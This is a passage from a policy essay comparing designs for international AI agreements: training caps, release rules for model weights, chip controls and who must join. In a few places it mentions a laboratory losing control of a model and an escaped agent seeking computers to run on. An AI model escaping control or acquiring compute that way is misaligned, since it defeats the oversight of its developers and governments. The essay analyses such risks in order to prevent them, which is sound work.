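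The second step also needs correcting. A government can sign a treaty on behalf of its residents, but signing doesn't stop someone with a private copy of an AI model from misusing it. Suppose measures such as checks on cloud customers and DNA orders stop one attacker in five. Even if every state carried them out, 8,000 out of 10,000 attackers would remain.

| What the agreement does | Chance of publication | Chance of an attack after publication | Overall chance |
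|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.5% | 63% | 55% |
| Every state checks users, and nobody limits release | 87.5% | 55% | 48% |
| Two of the three publishing states limit release | 50% | 63% | 32% |
| Two limit release, and every state checks users | 50% | 55% | 28% |
| All three limit release | 0% | – | 0% |

With these figures, two governments limiting release would reduce the risk more than 190 governments checking users. The result would reverse if the checks worked much better. If they stopped nine attackers in ten, the overall chance without any release limit would be about 8%. Checks that effective are plausible for DNA orders, where a few companies handle the sales, but not for private copies of a hacking model.

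The zero in the last row applies only to unpublished models. Once a dangerous model is published, the chance of publication is 100% for every later year, and only the downstream checks remain. A release rule that holds for three years and then fails therefore delays publication by three years.

Attackers' chances also rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to publishers. Someone may post a ready-made attack tool that helps them all, or a software company may fix the flaw they were all using. Suppose each attacker's chance is 0.02% in half of all years and zero in the others. The average is still 0.01%, and the expected number of attacks is still one a year, but the chance of at least one attack in a given year falls to 43%. Attacks then come in bunches, which is harder on hospitals and emergency services than one would expect from the lower percentage.

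The same is true of the laboratories. They use similar training methods and learn from each other's models, so a fault that one misses may be present in all three. If all three always failed in the same years, the yearly chance of at least one failing would be 10% instead of 27%. But in those years, no laboratory would have a trustworthy frontier system to help the others with.

### Who must join in four proposals

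*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) concluded that governance may have to apply to all countries, particularly those whose companies are at the frontier. Later proposals are more definite about which states should join first.

| Proposal | Members | What non-parties face |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | No AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members, and sanctions, sabotage or force if they try to build superintelligence |
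| Finke | The NATO countries and China | Pressure to sign |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | None, because great powers deter one another | Efforts to keep chips and weights away from rogue actors |
| Belfield | Any state whose AI rules an international agency certifies | No imports of advanced chips |

Scher and colleagues want a halt that covers every country. They estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. On that estimate, an agreement between the two countries is enough to start a halt but not to sustain one that might last decades.

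The draft agreement lets its governing council, at first just the United States and China, amend it by consensus. Other members may suggest amendments, but the council can ignore them. A country such as Brazil or Nigeria would therefore be accepting rules that the United States and China could later change without its consent. The stated reason is the need for speed. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign, would declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear materials.

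Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign while some weaker states stay out. Finke means this as a pessimistic case, since he expects members to press everyone else to join. These founding members would include the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, but not Taiwan or South Korea. South Korean companies make much of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A non-party with friendly suppliers in either Taiwan or South Korea would be much harder to hold back.

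In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Toner criticizes, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely less on membership. They expect a great power to sabotage a rival's project if the rival seems about to gain a decisive advantage in AI, and they want mutual fear of sabotage to restrain both sides. For terrorists and rogue states they propose non-proliferation instead, which comes close to treating the two risks separately. But the threat of sabotage only works against a project that rivals can see and disable in time, so it doesn't help with a model that is already on thousands of hard drives.

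*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes international institutions modeled on nuclear ones. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would set safeguards and monitor whether states followed them. A separate agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would let only compliant states import the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that the supply chain for these chips is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each export-controlled nuclear-related good has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

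Belfield's plan assumes that dangerous models need enormous training runs, and Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved a great deal or training could be spread over many sites. The assumption fits loss of control better than misuse. Training Kimi K2.5 took roughly 670 chips for 100 days, and a state could probably obtain that many despite an export ban. Belfield also proposes that the US and its allies build frontier AI jointly, and make agreements with adversaries in the final phase. That order would leave China, the source of the leading open models, out until the end.

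### Rewards and penalties for staying out

Two environmental treaties show how much the treatment of non-parties matters. Almost every country joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, and from 1990 they compensated developing countries for the extra cost of complying. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change limited the emissions of 38 wealthy countries and gave the rest little reason to act, and the United States never ratified it.

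Anomaly finds Barrett's comparison plausible but incomplete, because countries could replace ozone-destroying chemicals cheaply but could not do the same with fossil fuels. In AI, a country that gives up immediate publication of new weights has a fairly good substitute, since its companies and hospitals can use a tested open model a few months old or a newer one through a service. But a country that accepts a low training cap has no substitute for the models it would otherwise have built. A release rule therefore looks more like Montreal and a training cap more like Kyoto, so the cap will need stronger rewards and penalties to attract as many members.

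The main penalty in most proposals is withholding chips. The MIRI draft presumes that members will refuse to sell AI chips to non-parties, but still lets non-parties rent monitored chips inside member states. It also mentions the harsher options of banning these rentals and cutting non-parties off from AI services. Cutting off services would punish many ordinary users for their government's decision.

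In an essay on countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI's technical governance team also proposes banning imports of AI services from non-parties. The rewards it suggests for joining are access to the members' computing clusters, technical help and a smaller share of the monitoring costs for poorer countries. It argues that the agreement can work without every country because chips wear out, and a non-party that cannot replace them gradually falls behind.

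This argument is reasonable for large training runs but much weaker for misuse, because model weights don't wear out and an import ban cannot keep out a file that anyone can download for free. Penalties for publishing weights would have to fall on the state or the developer, by restricting access to chips, investment or foreign customers.

A penalty also has to be one that members will impose. Barrett points out that severe punishments usually hurt the countries that carry them out, which makes the threat less credible. Refusing to sell chips, for example, loses the seller money, and the seller will complain to its government. In Barrett's example of two countries cleaning up a shared lake, the treaty takes effect only if both ratify, and each keeps its promise only as long as the other does. A release rule could partly address the problem in the same way, by taking effect only when every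 state with a developer above a certain level had ratified. No government would then have to restrain its own companies while a rival's companies kept publishing. But a single holdout could delay the rule indefinitely.

### The case for near-universal membership

Even if a handful of states control the source, there are several good reasons to invite all the others.

Developers can move to countries outside an agreement. Few people can advance frontier AI, and MIRI worries that even a handful of them could give a non-party's program a large boost. A company that disliked a release rule could open an office in a country without one and publish from there. MIRI would make it illegal for members' citizens and companies to assist banned research anywhere, and would pay former AI developers to do safer work. The ban on assistance would be oppressive if it covered ordinary machine learning. Most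 governments could easily make the simpler promise not to host a developer that is evading another member's rules.

Chips can move too, or people can use them from abroad. A country with cheap electricity and no AI company of its own may still host a data center where somebody else trains a model or runs thousands of agents. Its government would need to know who the data center's customers are.

Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays from a US-China dialogue organized with Tsinghua University, makes a similar argument about misuse. Kyle Chan proposes that the United States and China agree on common safety guidelines for models, share information about people who try to misuse them, and set up emergency channels. Common guidelines would prevent "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker picks the least restricted model in either country. Zheng Lefeng replies that attackers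 can also look for less restricted models in all the other countries, so cooperation between the two is necessary but far from sufficient.

Zheng describes how the nuclear regime came to restrain terrorists although its main treaty is about states. Controls on materials made weapons hard to acquire, each government took responsibility for the companies and people on its territory, and the great powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng doubts that material controls can work for AI, which is cheap, commercial and easy to copy, but the other two measures might. Michael O'Hanlon is also cautious, because computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier, but he sees promise in screening people who want to use advanced equipment for making DNA.

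States with no influence over AI development also have a stake in regulating it. In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues that the more leverage actors have over AI, the less interest they have in regulating it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) quotes this argument and notes that Chesterman attributes the pattern partly to the shift of power from public to private hands. A hospital in Ghana could lose its records to a gang using a model from Beijing or San Francisco, even though Ghana's government had no say in whether the model was released. An agreement written only by AI powers may neglect such harm even if it achieves their aims.

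Qi Haotian writes in the same collection that many developing countries are more exposed to AI-enabled crime and less able to respond. Qi wants the United States and China to help them build that capacity, and warns that broad restrictions on the spread of AI could widen existing gaps. The warning applies to any agreement whose main penalty is to withhold chips. A country might fail certification only because it has no inspectors, and losing access to chips would make it poorer without making it safer.

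Smallpox eradication may be a better model. According to Barrett's chapter, international assistance for it totaled about $98 million, and the United States alone then saved around $150 million a year because it no longer had to vaccinate. Rich countries would likewise serve their own interests by paying for DNA screening and police training abroad, though the return would be much less certain because no one can eradicate misuse.

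Each additional government can slow negotiations or weaken an agreement's text, and wide membership is little evidence that the agreement works. When SARS broke out in China in late 2002, China was already bound by the International Health Regulations, which apply to every member of the World Health Organization that does not opt out. But the regulations required reports of only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty under them to report SARS, and the disease spread around the world. A universal agreement on AI incidents could fail in the same way if its list of reportable events were short and hard to update.

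### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No agreement that covers the source can work without the United States and China, and they have made each other only modest promises so far. Zheng recounts that their first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no substantive result. Later that year, in Lima, their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2025 meeting in Busan produced a call for more cooperation on AI, and the dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 followed.

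The channel could matter a good deal in a crisis. Chan gives the example of an attacker who makes an operation against one country look as if it came from the other. After the Hugging Face break-in, the victim took five days to learn whose agents were responsible, and two nuclear powers might not wait that long. But the channel does not oblige either country to prevent incidents, limit training or delay a release.

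The United States has also objected to global rules on principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the country rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. While that remains US policy, an agency with its own inspectors and the power to halt training is not achievable.

Less ambitious forms might still be possible. Each country could pass a law requiring testing before weights are released, and share the results with the other. China's draft export catalogue already gives Beijing most of the legal basis it would need. Each side would check the other through its own intelligence services and by testing the published models, which anyone can download. This would work better for release than for internal use, because outsiders can see a release but may never learn what happened inside a laboratory.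 Qi recommends starting with small, separate steps like these, arguing that rivals are more likely to build trust through practice than through declarations.

### Three designs and four cases

Comparing how three hypothetical agreements handle particular failures makes the differences between their obligations clearer. The first contains only a training cap and the chip controls needed to enforce it. The second contains only a rule that developers must test new models and wait before publishing weights. The third contains both. China and the United States belong to all three.

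| Case | Training cap only | Release rule only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A non-party publishes weights | Slows it, if it needs members' chips | Removes the easiest copies to find | Slows it and removes some copies |
| A non-party builds a large cluster | Good chance of detection and delay | No effect | Good chance of detection and delay |
| A member's laboratory loses control internally | Helps only if the cap is low | No effect | Helps only if the cap is low |
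| A criminal group uses an old open model | Almost no effect | No effect | Almost no effect |

In the first case, the non-party needs only about 84 eight-chip servers to train a model like Kimi K2.5, and it might smuggle them in or already have them. Members could tell hosting sites to refuse the model, but their residents could still download it from elsewhere. The only good remedy is to bring that state into the agreement beforehand, so every state with a capable developer must join for a release rule to work.

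A training cap works best against large clusters. A run on the scale of Grok 4 needs about 58,000 chips for 100 days. Those chips would draw roughly 116 megawatts, which satellites and electricity records can reveal. Members would then have time to protest, withhold replacement chips and impose sanctions. A non-party that made its own chips would be harder to stop. China is the obvious candidate, so its membership matters even more here than its current number of chips suggests.

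The third case is the one that resembles the summer of 2026, and neither rule deals with it well. A cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP would prevent the laboratory from training new frontier models, but the laboratory could keep using those it already had. A higher cap would also let it train new ones. A release rule would not apply, because the company never meant to publish the prototype. The rule could even make matters worse if companies responded by keeping more of their strongest models for internal use. Preventing this case requires outside evaluators and reports on internal use, which an agreement can add to any of the three designs. These measures require no new members, because the laboratory is already in a member state.

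Neither rule reaches the criminal group with an old model. The limit on further training might stop the group from improving the model much, but some clusters capable of useful fine-tuning are too small for anyone to declare. Only software fixes, cloud checks, DNA screening and the police can help, and most of those depend on countries that would never have been important enough to invite to negotiations on training caps.

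So an agreement with both rules has good prospects in only one of the four cases. To cover the other three, its designers must add duties inside the laboratory, bring in every capable publisher and get many states to improve their defenses.

### One agreement or two

A treaty on loss of control could cover the few states that can build frontier agents, while a separate treaty on misuse could cover all states. A dispute over training caps would then not delay DNA screening, and a government that rejects the idea of superintelligence could still join efforts against ransomware. Scher and colleagues expect that several agreements would cover the contents of their draft, just as separate treaties established the IAEA, limited the spread of nuclear weapons and reduced the American and Soviet arsenals.

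A single treaty has advantages too. The same inspectors could look at training, security and tests before release. The treaty would also cover an agent that somebody deliberately set loose, which two treaties with separate definitions might each leave out. A single treaty also allows the United States and China to bargain. China's developers gain most from publishing weights, while American companies gain most from being first at the frontier. If the United States agreed to wait before building the next model and China agreed to wait before publishing, each would get something for what it gave up. If the two waits were negotiated separately, each would look like a one-sided concession.

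That bargain is the best reason not to divide the treaties by risk. The states that must accept a release rule are almost the same as those that must accept limits on training and internal use. A treaty on misuse would have to combine the hardest promises from those few states with easy promises from 180 others, which might delay the easy ones for years.

Dividing the agreements by stage makes more sense. A small agreement would bind the states that train strong models or supply the chips, and would cover training, internal use, security and release, whichever risk each rule mainly addresses. A wide one would cover checks on cloud customers, DNA screening, criminal law, incident reports, help with defense, and the promise not to shelter developers who are evading the rules. Most of its duties would concern misuse, but the cloud checks would also make it harder for an escaped agent to find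 computers to run on.

The two agreements should share one definition of a reportable incident and one place to report it, so that a victim who cannot tell an escaped agent from a human intruder doesn't have to choose between the agreements. The chip suppliers in the small agreement could also make large sales conditional on joining the wide one, as Belfield proposes for certification. To meet Qi's objection, the suppliers would have to pay for the inspectors that poorer countries lack and allow a few years to train them.

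Supporters of a single universal treaty can fairly object that this excludes most countries from the important decisions. Observers, published test results and a right to demand an explanation after an incident would partly answer that objection. Giving all 190 states a vote on training caps would answer it fully, but the United States and China would almost certainly refuse to join on those terms.

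The small group will also grow. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the 670 chips that trained Kimi K2.5 become 223 after one year, 74 after two and 25 after three. Universities and medium-sized companies in dozens of countries own that many. The small agreement should therefore define its members by a test, such as whether a country has a developer that has trained a model above a certain level of ability, rather than by a list of names. When a country passes the test, the existing members would invite it to join and could make further chip sales depend on its answer. For any fixed level of ability, so many countries will eventually pass the test that control at the source stops working. The wide agreement has until then to get its defenses in place.
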